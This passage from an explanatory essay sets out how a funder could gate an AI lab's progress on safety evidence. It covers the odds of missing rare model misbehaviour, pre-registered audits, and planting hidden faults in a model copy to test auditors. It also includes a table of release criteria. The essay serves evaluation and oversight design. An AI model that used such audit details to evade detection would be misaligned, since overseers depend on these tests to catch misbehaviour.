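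In one small example, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of agent safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. When they expanded the group to 18 models, the correlation became +0.02. Reporting this was more useful than publishing the first result alone, because a developer who believed that result might have sacrificed one kind of safety to improve the other.

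A team could earn credit for a weak search. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a team that tries 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 300 runs, the chance is 5%. The funder can therefore ask teams to register their question, method and number of runs, and have outside scientists approve the plan before anyone knows the result.

Reviewers can also plant a fault in a copy of the model without telling the team where it is. If the team finds the planted fault but no faults in the original, that is better evidence that the original is safe than if it finds no faults in either. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, though, so this would test the team's competence without proving the original safe.

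### A model gate for a public lab

The lab with 40 researchers had 10 people on safety and 18 months to reach a benchmark score. A better gate for the lab could combine all five designs. The numbers are illustrative.

| Criterion | Evidence | Reviewer | If the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability target | Score on hidden questions | The funder | Six more months, once; the lab closes after a second miss |
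| Safety minimum | At most 5 serious failures in 1,000 hidden scenarios, in each of three versions of the test | A public testing institute | No release and no larger model until it passes |
| Safety case for the next training run | A written argument, plus a second team's attempt to refute it | The same institute, with a veto | Training does not start, but staff stay funded |
| Reserved share | Monthly records showing 25% of staff time and computing on approved safety projects | An outside auditor | The lab makes up the shortfall from its capability budget the next quarter |
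| Quality of safety research | Registered plans and all results, including negative ones | A panel of outside scientists | The lab replaces weak projects, and the money stays with safety |
| Size of the next budget | A total with 60% for capability and 40% for safety | The funder | No increase |

The first five rows are thresholds, so a high benchmark score can't make up for a failed safety test. The weighted total in the last row gives a lab that meets every minimum a reason to do better. The safety limit allows a few failures because a model that fails in 0.1% of scenarios should not lose approval through bad luck. A model that fails in 1% of scenarios would have only about a 7% chance of passing each version of the test.

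In month 14 the benchmark score is again too low, and the director considers moving the ten safety researchers. They are exactly 25% of the staff, so moving even one would break the rule. If the director moved all ten for months 14 and 15, capability work would gain 20 person-months. The lab would then have to give the same amount back to safety work in months 16 to 18, just before the review, when the director most needs people on the benchmark.

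A director could still try this in the final quarter and promise to make up the time after the review. The funder can prevent that by refusing to review the benchmark score until the lab has made up any shortfall. The extension also makes this less tempting, because a first miss would delay the lab by six months rather than close it.

This gate would cost more than a benchmark. The testing institute would have to write and run 3,000 scenarios, keep them secret and replace any that leaked. A country without such an institute could pay a foreign one, but it would have to give that institute access to its model. The director would still choose who works on safety, and could assign the lab's weakest researchers to it. The auditor would count their hours as usual, so probably only the panel that reads their work would notice.
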